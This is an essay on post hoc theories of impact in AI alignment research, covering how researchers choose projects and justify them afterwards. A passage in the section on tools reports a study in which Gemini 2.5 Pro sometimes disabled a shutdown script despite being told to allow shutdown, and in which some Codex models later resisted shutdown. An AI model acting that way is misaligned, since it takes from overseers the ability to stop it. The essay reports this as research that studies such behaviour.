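# Post Hoc Theories of Impact: Justifying Alignment Research Already Chosen

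## What is a theory of impact, and when is it post hoc?

A theory of impact is a stated chain of steps from a research result to a better outcome. In AI safety, the field that works to prevent serious harm from AI systems, that outcome is usually lower risk from advanced AI. Many people also call this a "theory of change". A chain with each step named is a pathway, and a project may have several. Theories of impact are common in alignment research, the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Researchers write them for funders and supervisors, and sometimes for themselves.

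A theory of impact is post hoc when its author wrote it after choosing the project. This timing alone is no reason to criticize it, but it raises the suspicion that the project was chosen because it was interesting, suited a career or used tools the researcher already had, and that the steps leading from the project to a safer world played no part in the choice.

### From job training to AI safety

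The idea comes from programme evaluation, the discipline that studies whether social programmes work. In *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory* (1995), Carol Weiss proposed that evaluators of American anti-poverty initiatives should examine the initiatives' underlying "theories of change" as well as their final outcomes. Her simplest example is a job-training scheme for disadvantaged young people, whose sponsors assume that the young people lack jobs because they lack skills and work habits. This assumption can be broken down into a long series of "micro-steps". Young people must hear of the scheme, sign up, attend regularly, learn what the trainers teach and look for work. Jobs with adequate pay must exist in the trade they learned, employers must hire them, and they must stay. Any of these steps can fail. Weiss estimates that, in the best cases, such schemes raise the employment rate among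 participants by perhaps 5 to 10 percent.

These theories of change were post hoc by design, written for programmes that already existed. In Weiss's experience, programme staff had usually not thought their assumptions through and worked from training, common sense and observation. The evaluator's job was to draw the theory out of them and then collect data on each step to see where the theory failed. Writing the theory late did no harm, because the evaluator was going to test it.

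Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, made the theory of change mainly a planning tool. *Theory of change*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, describes a chain from activities (distributing bed nets) through outputs (people have nets) and intermediate outcomes (they use them, and fewer catch malaria) to impact (lives saved). The advice to authors is to map the chain backwards from the impact. Reviewers should look for the evidence behind each step, the author's confidence in that step, and a clear statement of who acts.

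That last item matters a great deal for research because a paper, unlike a bed net, protects nobody until someone acts differently because of it. The decision-maker is the person or body that would have to do so. Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, models research impact around this decision-maker. Somewhere down the causal chain, an AI researcher, a chief executive, a general or a head of state makes a consequential decision, and research has value if it supplied "assets" that help them decide well. These assets include written answers, but also expertise, credibility and a larger pool of competent people. Dafoe's personal estimate is that the assets other than written answers account for perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research. If that is anywhere near right, a researcher can have a good reason to continue a project whose written result no decision-maker needs.

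Some institutions now require a theory of impact. MATS, a programme that trains new alignment researchers under experienced mentors, required every scholar in its winter 2023–24 cohort to submit a research plan that included a theory of change halfway through the research phase. For the following summer's cohort, MATS's *Research Plan* (2024) gave the theory of change 40 of 100 points. Graders looked for a reasonable mechanism, stated assumptions and possible failure modes. No rubric item covered whether the scholar would drop the project if the mechanism turned out not to work.

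### Interpretability, sparse autoencoders and evaluations

The problem is easiest to follow through particular research, and two areas of alignment work serve well.

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through many layers of arithmetic. Anyone with access to the model can read these numbers, but hardly any of them mean something individually. Researchers therefore look for meaningful patterns, such as a combination of activations that is high whenever the text is in French. One hope is that this work will help with auditing. *Impact stories for model internals*, the write-up of a 2023 workshop exercise attended largely by people already excited about such research, describes auditing as a check on whether a model that does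 well on every training example has learned the right thing. An auditor might find knowledge of bioweapons, or a tendency to behave differently once in use. The write-up also lists ten other pathways to impact.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to break a model's internal activity into many separate, hopefully meaningful, features. The difficulty it addresses is that a model seems to represent more concepts than it has activations, by giving each concept a direction that overlaps a little with the others. The SAE takes a list x of activations and computes a much longer list f = ReLU(Wx + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. From f it rebuilds the original as x̂ = Vf + c. In the standard version, training adjusts W, V, b and c to make this quantity small:

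‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term grows with the total activity in f, so it pushes most entries to zero, and λ sets how strongly. If all goes well, only a few features are active on any piece of text, and a researcher can read the texts that activate a feature and name it. The definition includes "hopefully" because no term in the formula rewards features for being meaningful.

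Researchers cannot test these methods on AI systems that do not exist yet, so they use proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for the real goal. For example, catching a small model in a lie that its trainers taught it to tell is a proxy task for catching a powerful model in a lie of its own. A score on a proxy task means little unless researchers compare the new method with a baseline, which is the simplest existing method. For SAEs, a natural baseline is the linear probe, a weighted sum of activations fitted to labelled examples, such as true and false answers.

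An evaluation tests what an AI model can do or tends to do, to inform a judgement about its risk. Evaluators might give a model a set of hacking exercises and count how many it completes, or put it in a simulated office where deceiving the user would help it reach its goal and record how often it does so. The survey *shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* describes the aim as tools that can reliably check for a given capability or form of misalignment, and notes that testers tend to draw small samples from a vast space. In theory, evaluations reduce risk when a test reveals a danger and whoever is responsible restricts the model or holds it back. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists a risk framework for each of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, and such a framework is one place where a test result could change a decision.

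### Back-chaining and forward-chaining

Back-chaining means choosing a project by reasoning backwards from the desired outcome. Michael Aird's workshop slides, *Building a Theory of Change for Your Research*, give an example from nuclear policy. The researcher starts with the goal of reducing existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster. The researcher then narrows the focus to nuclear risk, then to very large nuclear wars, then to huge increases in arsenals, which certain funders might help to prevent. The researcher chooses a research question last, by asking those funders what they are unsure about.

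Forward-chaining means choosing a project by starting from what can be done now and seeing where it leads. In *How I select alignment research projects*, Perez, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, describes sometimes starting from a problem and sometimes from a technique that seems to be working. In the second case, Perez pursues the technique and thinks "maybe in parallel or after" about which problem it would help with. One small project began when Perez woke up with an idea for a question that might reveal whether a model knows it is in training or under test. Perez knew that other people thought the subject important, but tried the question without having ranked the subject against alternatives. Early experiments of this sort take a few hours, sometimes a few messages, so little is lost if the direction proves unimportant. It would be pedantic to demand a theory of impact for an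 afternoon's work, but not for a year's work.

The problem arises when someone forward-chains to a project and then writes it up as though they had back-chained. Effective Thesis' *Theory of Change for High Impact Research*, a guide for students, unintentionally illustrates the difference. Its opening example is a student who writes, "My thesis focuses on mechanistic interpretability because AI Safety is an important problem." The guide says this is not yet a theory of change. In the improved version, the student identifies a decision-maker, a company whose internal policies the thesis might influence, and the thesis now compares safety protocols for deploying AI models instead of studying interpretability. Reasoning from the decision-maker changed the topic rather than improving the argument for the original one. A student who kept the interpretability project and merely added the company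 to the last paragraph would have followed the guide's format without back-chaining.

### Four histories and a test

A persuasive theory of impact can arise in at least four ways. It may be a plan, which its author worked out beforehand and used to choose the project. It may be a sound reason that the author discovered after starting the project on other grounds, and on which the project now depends. It may be a rationalization, which its author believes but on which the choice does not depend, so that refuting it would not change the project. Or it may be an embellishment, which its author knows to be exaggerated and wrote to satisfy a funder, employer or reviewer. Dafoe briefly notes the temptation to embellish, since researchers have grant incentives to tell a compelling and concrete story about the value of their work.

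Dates distinguish the plan from the other three, but they don't separate a sound reason found late from the two worse kinds. They are also hard to interpret, because a document's date shows only when it was written, and the reasoning may be older. A staff member of Charity Entrepreneurship, which trains charity founders, admits in *Nailing the basics* that the organisation taught theories of change to its participants for some time before putting its own on its website. That doesn't mean the organisation had been working without reasons.

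A better test is whether the project would stop or change if someone showed the pathway to be false. It would if the pathway was the plan or a sound reason discovered later, but not if it was a rationalization or an embellishment, which differ only in whether the author believes it.

An invented case makes this concrete. A student with a background in linear algebra spends a year studying features in a small language model. Her project description ends as follows:

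> Future AI models may behave well in tests and deceive their users afterwards. If developers could read the features inside a model, they could search for signs of deception before release and hold back any model that showed them. Such a search is only as reliable as the features. This project measures whether a sparse autoencoder finds the same features in a small language model when we retrain the autoencoder from a different random start.

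Suppose that halfway through the year another group publishes a comparison with the baseline, a linear probe. The probe catches deceptive answers more reliably than SAE features do, with a fraction of the compute, and adding the features to the probe does not improve detection. Developers now have no reason to search the features, however stable they are.

Perhaps the student instead started the year with no project. She worried about models that hide what they know, and decided that the developer's release team could keep such a model from the public. She then asked what that team lacked, and after some weeks chose to study the reliability of SAE features. She considered her linear algebra last, as a reason why she in particular could do the work. Her statement is a plan, and when the probe result appears, she puts the autoencoders aside and starts studying where probes fail.

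Suppose instead that she began by asking how many nearly perpendicular directions fit into a space, and used a language model because it was convenient. Three months in, she read about auditing and saw that an auditor would need to know whether her features were stable, which she had treated as a side issue. She cut most of the geometry and spent her computing budget on retraining. Her new reason for the work is sound even though she found it later, and the probe result undermines it just as much, so she cancels the remaining runs. If she returns to the geometry, she describes it as mathematics rather than alignment research.

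Suppose the researcher studies the same geometry, but starts reading about auditing because she has to submit a form with a theory of change to her training programme by Friday. She has already planned the stability runs. She finds the auditing argument convincing and writes it down, but doesn't change any of her experiments. After the probe result, she thinks for an evening and concludes that her features will be useful for editing models instead. On Monday she starts the run she would have started anyway. She is rationalizing work she had already chosen, even though she sincerely believes each justification.

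In the remaining version, she fills in the same form without believing what she writes. She thinks there is almost no chance that any developer will ever use her features, but she includes a paragraph about deception because she expects the grant panel to like it. The probe result does not surprise her, and she rewrites the paragraph for the next application.

All four students submitted the same statement, so a reader who has only the text cannot tell which student wrote it, although some features of a text can make one explanation more likely. A supervisor with dated drafts could tell which statement was the plan. To distinguish the late reason from the rationalization, the supervisor would also need to know how each student responded to the probe result. The rationalizer and the embellisher would still look alike, because both continue with the same experiments.

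The test needs care when a project rests on several pathways, because the loss of one should not end it. The student who moves from auditing to model editing could be right that editing is also a good reason. A fairer question for her is whether any finding, or set of findings, would lead her to do something else. Training can also justify a project. In Effective Thesis's strongest sample statement, the student concedes that the company may ignore the results, but adds that the project will build skills and connections for a later job in AI safety. Refuting the company pathway would leave the training reason intact, and the student has been open about both. It would be different if training were the only real reason and the statement mentioned only the company. Finishing a project whose rationale has collapsed also proves little if only two weeks remain, because so little work is left. The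 researcher's choice of next project is better evidence.

A researcher's work can also stop depending on her theory of impact. Suppose the student who back-chained stays with autoencoders for three years, publishes on them and takes a job on the strength of those papers, and the probe result appears only after that. If she carries on as before, the statement she wrote before choosing the project has become a rationalization, even though its date and wording haven't changed.

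## Why are alignment projects chosen for reasons other than impact?

Interest, career fit and available tools influence the choice of projects in every science, but alignment research has few checks on them. Nobody can yet measure how much a given paper lowers the risk from future AI systems, so a researcher who chose badly may never find out. The evidence on how much these factors influence the field is mostly rough counts and personal testimony, plus one large study of fellowship applications in other sciences.

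### Interest and career fit

In 2023 Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who teaches AI safety courses, gathered figures on what newcomers to the field were choosing. At ARENA, an advanced training programme, 14 of the 16 final projects that June were on interpretability. Apart Research's interpretability hackathons drew 3.12 times as many participants as its other technical hackathons. All the students at the last three bootcamps run by Segerie's organisation had started out interested in interpretability. At MATS, the interpretability streams were among the hardest to get into.

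Segerie described making the same choice. Segerie had a background in mathematics and machine learning, wondered how to "recycle" it, and went into interpretability "without asking too many questions". Later, as a teacher, Segerie steered others towards interpretability, and came to think that this had been too many people.

That confession is more informative than the counts because it includes a reason for the choice. But it was written from memory, after the writer had decided that most of the arguments for interpretability were weak. People who have changed their minds may remember their original decision as more thoughtless than it was.

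The counts don't show why students chose their projects. A student who back-chained to interpretability could have chosen any of the 14 ARENA projects. Students also tend to choose a final project on a subject they have just spent weeks studying. Segerie had enough interpretability material for ten hours of class and considered it a very engaging introduction to AI research, so it may be popular partly because it works well for teaching. A final project is mostly practice, so a student loses little by picking an unimportant topic. The hackathon ratio is reported without attendance numbers and leaves out a hackathon on governance. All these figures are more than three years old and describe beginners. Segerie was less confident that senior researchers were choosing interpretability too often.

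A count also can't show that a share is too high without some idea of the right share. One commenter disagreed strongly with Segerie and thought interpretability was the best available route to a principled understanding of deep learning, but still thought the figures for junior researchers showed that people were probably overweighting it.

At two hackathons on spurious correlations, where a model gets the right answer by relying on a misleading cue, Segerie strongly encouraged the teams to use interpretability, but none of them did. Segerie admitted that this was weak evidence, and the teams may just have been short of time. Still, it is what one would expect if interpretability attracts people more as a subject than as a tool for a particular job.

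Interest and fit can both be good reasons, though. A project's impact depends on how much the problem matters and how much the researcher can add, so it would be foolish to ignore a background in linear algebra. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which in 2025 gave up the aim of fully reverse-engineering neural networks, advises researchers to choose the most important problems that suit their comparative advantage. The team also accepts that people are often much more productive when they find their work exciting. But a researcher who asks only how to use a mathematics degree would reach the same answer even if the problem didn't matter.

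The DeepMind team expects curiosity-driven research to be over-represented in the field relative to its value, because many researchers find it the most appealing work. The team concedes that the size of the excess is hard to judge.

### Tools already to hand

The same team also reported a strong bias among interpretability researchers, "including ourselves", towards exciting and intellectually satisfying techniques, and said this bias often led to poor decisions about how to approach a problem.

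One of its investigations shows what can happen when researchers resist the bias. The team gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a set of math problems in a command-line environment and warned it that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown before it had finished the set. The shutdown script was in the same environment, and the model sometimes disabled it, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. This looks like self-preservation, and an interpretability team might naturally search the model's activations for a corresponding feature.

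The researchers first read the reasoning that the model wrote before it acted. This suggested that the model was confused about which instruction took priority, since it could not both finish the problems and accept the shutdown. They then changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute precedence, and the model complied every time. They stopped there, without using any technique that looks inside the model. The explanation may not cover every model, because another group, Palisade, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt. But it answered the team's question about Gemini, and a project designed around sparse autoencoders would have taken much longer to reach the same answer, if it reached one at all.

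Strictly, the admission is about methods. A team can choose an important problem and then waste three months on it with an elaborate technique. But a favourite technique can also decide the topic, because a researcher who wants to use it will look for questions it can answer. Segerie's example from mechanistic interpretability is induction heads, which are components that help a language model continue a pattern it has already seen in the text. Segerie thinks researchers studied them in the first place because they were easy to study.

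Starting from a technique can also be sensible. Techniques that work are scarce, and Perez, who sometimes starts from one and then looks for uses, is not obviously making a mistake. DeepMind's team asks researchers to try simple methods before complicated ones, even on a problem they chose because they believed only interpretability could solve it. If prompting is enough, that belief was wrong, but a researcher who never tries prompting won't find out.

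### What evaluators reward

Like researchers, funders have preferences, and other sciences have better data on funders' preferences. In *What Matters in Funding*, Ayoubi, Barbosu and colleagues analysed 2,494 applications made from 2015 to 2019 for the Sloan Research Fellowship, a two-year award of roughly $70,000 for early-career scientists in the United States and Canada. The applications covered five fields, including neuroscience and physics, and about 16 percent succeeded.

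The study asked whether applicants did better when they proposed to continue what they had already been doing. The researchers used Word2vec, a neural-network method that represents words as vectors, to turn each research proposal and each abstract of the applicant's earlier papers into a vector. They measured the similarity of two texts a and b by the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

cos θ = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

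Similarity equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. A proposal counted as coherent if its similarity to at least one of the applicant's earlier papers was above 0.85. About two thirds of proposals met this threshold.

In life sciences and chemistry, coherence increased the chance of winning by 6.6 percentage points, which is a lot when most applicants fail. The advantage shrank by 1.7 points for each year since the applicant had published their most similar paper, so it went mainly to people continuing their latest work.

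The result is less solid across all fields combined, where the estimate fell to 3.4 points and was no longer statistically significant once Ayoubi and colleagues accounted for age, university, publication record and other characteristics. The journal version, *Research Direction and Science Evaluation* (2025), also emphasises differences between fields. In physics, publication and citation counts mattered more than research direction.

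Applicants in life sciences and chemistry gained about ten points if their proposal resembled an article in *Nature* or *Science*, the two leading general science journals. This advantage was larger than the one from continuity, and it too faded as the article aged. A committee might reasonably prefer topics that their editors consider important, or it might be following a trend. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

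The Sloan committees may also have had legitimate reasons to favor coherence. Someone who has already published on a subject is more likely to complete a project on it, and the committees were looking for promising scientists rather than the most useful projects. The study observed who won, but it did not test whether applicants changed their plans to win, and none of them were applying for AI safety grants. If safety funders have similar preferences, though, a researcher's first topic matters more than it seems at the time. A student who chose hers for its elegant mathematics will find it easiest to get her next grant for more of the same work, which gives her a reason to continue that is unrelated to her original interest or to AI risk.

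### Selection without self-deception

A field can also drift towards convenient problems even when nobody in it chooses a project for a bad reason. Alignment researcher John Wentworth explains how in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), a harsh assessment of the field. He compares most AI safety work to the old joke about a drunk man who loses his keys in the park but searches under a streetlight because he can see there. He assumes that most of the field is "streetlighting", or working on easy problems instead of ones likely to decide whether humanity survives, and focuses on how this came about.

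A selection model provides most of the explanation. Two new researchers, Alice and Bob, finish a computer science degree and get a place on a training programme or a short grant. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people cannot check the answer. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge reach the truth. After a few months, Alice understands why her problem is hard, correctly sees that she is making no progress, and moves to technical work on AI governance. She might instead have burned out, or lost her funding for lack of results. Bob has some small but tangible results and feels that he is making progress, so he continues, and his funders keep paying him.

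Funders can easily see that a researcher has produced something, but they can hardly measure how the work affects humanity's chances, so they reward visible output. When this happens to hundreds of researchers, most of those who remain in the field are working on tractable problems.

Suppose 100 newcomers enter the field, half working on hard problems and half on easy ones. Each year, funders renew only those with tangible results, who make up 20 percent of the people on hard problems and 80 percent of those on easy ones. After two years, 2 researchers remain on hard problems and 32 on easy ones, so 94 percent of those left work on easy problems, even though none of them changed topic.

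This process doesn't require self-deception or foolish funders. Alice judges her prospects honestly, and Bob has results. Bob may also have worked backward to debate from a careful analysis of how AI could go wrong, which would make his theory of impact a real plan. Everyone in a field shaped this way could have sincerely stated a theory of impact before starting their project, so checking those statements one by one would reveal nothing wrong.

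As Wentworth points out, the model also doesn't show whether the easy problems are the wrong ones. The numbers above would be the same if Bob's work were the more valuable. A topic's popularity among established researchers is therefore poor evidence of whether it is important.

Wentworth adds a special case in which selection works on theories instead of people. The chief executive of an AI company wants to win the race to build artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human abilities) but also needs a safety strategy, so the executive consults two respected thinkers. One thinks alignment is so difficult that racing is indefensible. The other's view could, with some effort, support the idea that racing is sometimes good, and the company adopts a version even more favorable to racing. Both thinkers may have reached their views honestly. Whether the executive wants political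 cover or is sincerely worried but bad at noticing rationalization, the convenient theory is the one that spreads through the company.

A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* objected that its main example depends on two claims no theoretical argument has established: that Alice has no way forward, and that Bob's work is irrelevant. Some areas of science have proofs that rule out a whole class of solutions, but the commenter saw only worst-case objections here, which leave room for an untidy combination of partial methods. If those objections did rule out such combinations, the commenter would drop both lines of research. On this view, Alice gave up at the first obstacle. Funders would still be selecting for visible results, but the loss to the field would be patience with problems that only looked hopeless.

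It isn't clear what a funder should do instead. Another commenter noted that if good work can look like nothing for years, it becomes hard to decide whom to fund, and had no solution. A third pointed out that theoretical alignment research has no reliable signs that it is leading to anything useful. A funder who renewed grants for every researcher like Alice would also renew them for people who were making no progress. Selecting for tangible results is a crude but not irrational response to this uncertainty.

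However, selection by funders doesn't easily explain Segerie's figures. ARENA's students were finishing a course, and most had probably never applied for a renewal, so funders had little chance to filter them. Earlier selection may have influenced the students indirectly by determining who taught them and which examples they saw. If it didn't, something else drew them to interpretability before any funder had compared their results with anyone else's.

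### Turning away from the hard problem

Wentworth also doubts that selection is the whole explanation, having noticed individual newcomers drift towards easy problems. Wentworth proposes that they flinch, and illustrates this with Carol, a character who starts out on the same problem as Alice.

Carol notices that an AI system might tamper with the sensors people use to watch it. In extreme cases this would make failures undetectable, so researchers could no longer improve the system by trial and error, and training could not correct the unobserved behaviour. Carol briefly wonders whether the problem could be solved without relying on accurate sensors. In Wentworth's view, this is the first time she thinks about the real problem. Within seconds she sees that she has no idea where to begin. She turns back to something easier, and only then needs a reason for her choice.

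Carol may introduce an assumption that makes the problem simpler and say it can't be solved without that assumption. Wentworth mentions a workshop where people had to solve levels of the puzzle game *Baba Is You* on the first attempt, which apparently produced this reaction very reliably. Carol may instead say that solving an easier version will be useful progress, or that her work is meant for near-future AI systems, which will then help with the harder problems. Most often, according to Wentworth, she doesn't think about the gap between her work and the harder problems at all, because the people around her act as if her work were useful.

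If Carol's reasons arise in this way, they are rationalizations, and Wentworth predicts that if someone argues her out of one, she will soon find another. Most commonly, though, she has no theory of impact until she has to write one for an application.

However, other people hold the same views as Carol for good reasons. Using near-future AI systems to help align later ones is a serious strategy that a researcher could reach by back-chaining. Making partial progress on a problem too large for one person is another. Carol differs from these people only in a few seconds of private thought, and Wentworth offers no data about those seconds beyond personal impressions. Wentworth acknowledges speculating about what goes on in researchers' heads, expects them to find the account very unfair, and apologises.

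### The dispute over flinching

Some readers found the criticism unfair. One questioned whether the flinch happens, since people in the field gain respect for presenting new difficulties and new arguments that a problem is hard. This commenter agreed that researchers sometimes choose problems largely because they are tractable, but was not convinced that they flinch or mislead anyone. Nearly all the alignment researchers the commenter knew claimed to be working on the main problem, and the work of about 90 percent of them looked good by that standard. The commenter described them as clever people who cared about the outcome and would want to know if their work obviously could not help.

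One participant, who described themselves as a generalist and not an active researcher, had met 100 to 200 people whose main occupation was AI safety over about two years. This participant said the vast majority were doing work that was tractable, easy for others to understand and comfortable. Another recalled that people had been more open about their reasons five years earlier. They would say more or less aloud that the real problems were too difficult, that they had to eat and have friends, and that they would try to get funding for something vaguely related to AI safety.

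These impressions conflict less than they appear to, because work can be both comfortable and valuable. They also come from people describing their own acquaintances rather than from a sample. The recollection about eating and having friends isn't evidence of flinching, because researchers who talk like that know why they chose their projects. Any grand claim in their grant applications would be an embellishment.

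Critics of the field disagree about which research shows the streetlight effect. Commenting on *The Field of AI Alignment*, Segerie wrote that the same failure had drawn so many newcomers to interpretability, and thought it extended to some degree to alignment research as a whole. In the same discussion Wentworth, who proposed the flinching model, largely exempted interpretability, even though it is the topic with the best-documented pull on beginners. He considered about 90 percent of it poor, but thought that the pressures on the field did not seem too bad, and that interpretability might plausibly handle the core problems if there were roughly ten times as much time as there appeared to be.

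Another reply, signed AGO, applied the model to Wentworth himself. Wentworth recommends recruiting people with roughly the technical skill of a postdoctoral physicist, who can see ways into the hard problems, and mentions having studied a similarly broad range of subjects. AGO's parody describes a researcher named John who has to keep telling himself that only physicists do real work and who finds it easier to dismiss other people's research than to read it. The parody shows a real weakness in the model, because anyone's preference for one kind of research can be redescribed as a flinch from another kind, and if every defence counts as a further rationalization, the accused cannot answer.

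In the experience of one participant who had argued with many researchers about their work, few insisted that their project would solve alignment. Instead, they held on to the belief that "my research is high value". When shown that their approach was not enough, they usually accepted this but replied that the work was valuable anyway, might form part of a larger solution, or might lead to something better. Another participant said that this matched about half of their experience.

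The weaker belief is much harder to refute. A simple probe can be enough to refute the claim that a method will detect deception, but almost any competent result might be part of some larger solution. The person who proposed the refinement thought that researchers who defend their work this way seldom accept what the defense requires. To be useful in a larger solution, a component has to work alongside others that nobody has designed yet. A researcher who relies on this defense would have to let that demanding requirement shape the project, for instance by asking which results would still matter if the rest of the solution turned out differently from what they expect.

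## Do researchers believe the justifications they write?

Some researchers have said anonymously that they don't believe the justifications they write. The most detailed testimony comes from Britain and Australia, where public funders have asked applicants to predict how their research would benefit people outside universities. The British research councils introduced a "Pathways to Impact" statement in 2009, and the Australian Research Council (ARC) asked for a short statement of national benefit. Both are theories of impact, and many applicants feared that a weak one would lose them the grant.

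### What grant applicants admitted

Chubb and Watermeyer (2017), in *Artifice or integrity in the marketization of research impact*, drew on interviews with 50 academics about these statements. The interviewees worked at two research-intensive universities, one in Britain and one in Australia, and most were in mid-career or senior posts. In the doctoral thesis *Instrumentalism and epistemic responsibility*, Chubb (2017) reports the interviews in full and counts 51. The British university's research office gave Chubb a list of more than 500 recent grant applicants. Chubb chose about ten applicants to each research council and emailed them, and most agreed to take part. At the Australian university, the research office drew up the list and checked who was willing. Most of the British interviews took place in 2011 and the Australian ones in 2013.

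Some interviewees were blunt. A British chemistry professor said, "If I want to do basic science, I have to tell you lies." An Australian philosopher thought it virtually impossible to write an ARC application without lying. An Australian law professor said that anyone too ethical to bend the rules would be in trouble with their head of department, and called this deplorable. One remark comes close to defining embellishment: "would I believe it? No, would it help me get the money – yes."

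Others denied that they or their colleagues were lying. A soil scientist thought that researchers in remote fields were telling a good story about how their work might fit into a bigger picture, which took imagination rather than dishonesty. A psychologist said they could produce "nebulous statements" but would only be going through the motions. Chubb connects such answers with the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between lying and bullshitting. A liar keeps track of the truth to hide it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether a claim is true. An applicant with this attitude neither believes the statement nor knows it to be exaggerated, which puts them between rationalization and embellishment. This may be common, because checking whether a predicted benefit is realistic takes time and an applicant gains nothing by finding out that it isn't.

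Whether researchers believed their justifications also depended on their field. Applied researchers often found the question of impact easy to answer. A health scientist said that everything she did was for the sake of children's health and wellbeing, and an engineer said that research without impact was not really research. The Conversation's *Academics admit feeling pressure to embellish possible impact of research*, which the two researchers wrote for a general audience, locates the problem mainly in fields such as theoretical physics, aesthetics and literary theory, where any practical benefit is distant. Alignment research is hard to place in either group. Many people enter the field because they want to prevent harm, as the health scientist does, but the practical benefit of studying features in a small language model may be as distant as that of proving a theorem.

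### Why they exaggerated

Competition for money was the main reason interviewees gave, though several also spoke of protecting their discipline or their job. It was also unclear how much the statement mattered, since interviewees disagreed about whether impact was a deciding factor when they assessed applications. That uncertainty gives applicants a reason to make the statement sound as good as possible.

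Another reason was that many interviewees did not regard the statement as part of their research. A computer scientist described integrity in the research as one thing and wondered whether the pathway to impact was something separate. For someone who thinks this way, an inflated statement does not affect the science. But an invented justification can also change the research for the worse. An Australian languages professor worried about adding a fashionable component to satisfy the funder, since "it's not really where your heart is" and the project would probably be weaker for it.

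Applicants had more room to be honest than they thought. Chubb and Watermeyer point out in *Impact sensationalism* that the British councils said scientific excellence came first and that applicants who saw no route to impact could use the space to explain why. The councils also wanted a potential contribution, not a forecast. Some interviewees replied that asking applicants who will benefit, and how, is asking for a forecast, regardless of the guidance notes. It would also have taken some courage for applicants to write that they foresaw no impact when they were competing against people who foresaw a lot.

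Sometimes researchers don't write their justifications alone. During an Australian trial assessment of the impact of past research, university staff "polished, worked and manipulated" a soil scientist's draft. That draft described past impact rather than predicting it, but research offices help with applications too. When a reader wonders whether a researcher believed a particular sentence, someone else may have written it.

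### How common is it?

The interviews received wide coverage, and Times Higher Education reported that academics "routinely lie and exaggerate" about impact. The ARC's chief executive at the time, Aidan Byrne, disagreed. He told the Australian Broadcasting Corporation that a small number of proposals went too far, but that most were accurate and all received heavy scrutiny. He said the expert reviewers were good at telling plausible claims from fictitious ones.

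Byrne had a better overview of the applications than any interviewee, but also an interest in defending the system that produced them. The two accounts are also partly about different things. Reviewers can judge whether a claim is plausible, but an applicant can write a plausible paragraph without believing it. The student in the earlier example, who expects the grant panel to like a paragraph about deception, would easily pass Byrne's reviewers. Reviewers do catch cruder cases, such as that of a biologist in Chubb's sample who had received feedback that the impact statement was "a bit exaggerated".

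Interviews at two universities can show that embellishment happens and how people who do it explain themselves. Their admissions deserve some weight because they are embarrassing. The interviews can't show how many applications contain exaggerated claims. Chubb wanted a rich range of views and did not claim that the sample was representative. All the interviewees had experience of applying for grants at a research-intensive university, and Chubb expected some of them to vent their frustrations. Chubb also worked in research impact at a British institution at the time, which may have encouraged some interviewees to complain and others to be tactful. Many of the strongest remarks describe what colleagues do, and the interviewees may have judged them unfairly because they were competitors.

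UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which now includes the research councils, stopped requiring the Pathways to Impact plan and a shorter impact summary on 1 March 2020. According to the University of Westminster's *What we know about changes to Impact in UKRI proposals*, UKRI explained that the two documents had been of little use in funding decisions and that it also wanted to cut bureaucracy. UKRI did not give exaggeration as a reason. If it was right about the funding decisions, some applicants had compromised themselves for a document that hardly affected their chances.

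People who helped researchers with the Pathways to Impact form had already noticed that researchers often left it to the end, though it also gave them an occasion to seek advice, according to the University of Oxford's *What do the recent changes to Pathways to Impact mean*. UKRI's *What to include in your application* still tells applicants to consider how they might achieve impact throughout the project and to include this in the application itself. This might lead researchers to think about impact earlier, or they might just write the same paragraph in a different part of the application. In January 2022, two years after announcing that it would drop the requirement, UKRI opened a consultation on how applicants were handling impact, as Research Professional News' *Consultation follows controversial move to scrap Pathways to Impact requirement* reported.

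### Giving reasons for choices one didn't make

An interviewer can uncover embellishment because a researcher knows when she has embellished. Rationalization is harder to detect in an interview, since a researcher who believes her justification will repeat it. Psychologists have studied rationalization by setting up choices and controlling what influences them.

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to pick the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When the researchers asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position. When they suggested it, nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

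Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. When people explain a choice, they rely on shared ideas about why someone would make it, so their explanations resemble an outsider's guesses. These explanations are often right, because the real cause is often the one an outsider would guess, but they go wrong when the real cause doesn't seem like a reason.

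This is awkward for alignment researchers because their field gives them a good reason for almost any project. An outsider asked why someone chose an alignment project would guess that it was to make AI safer. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, a researcher whose real motive was the elegance of the mathematics could sincerely give the same answer. But shoppers choose stockings in a few moments, and the experimenters were studying an influence that hardly anyone would think to mention. A researcher who spent weeks comparing projects remembers the comparison, may have notes on it, and knows that she likes mathematics.

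In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons, but in three of the 15 trials used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, a later study, reports that participants in the 2005 experiment let 87 percent of the swaps pass at the time, and that about 70 percent remained undetected after the experiment. Some participants justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had, which could not have influenced the original decision. Johansson and Hall's team called the effect "choice blindness".

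Researchers also compared people's explanations for faces they had chosen with their explanations for faces that had been swapped in. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports no significant difference on measures such as certainty, specificity, emotionality and complexity. The detail and confidence of an explanation therefore did not show whether it had guided the choice.

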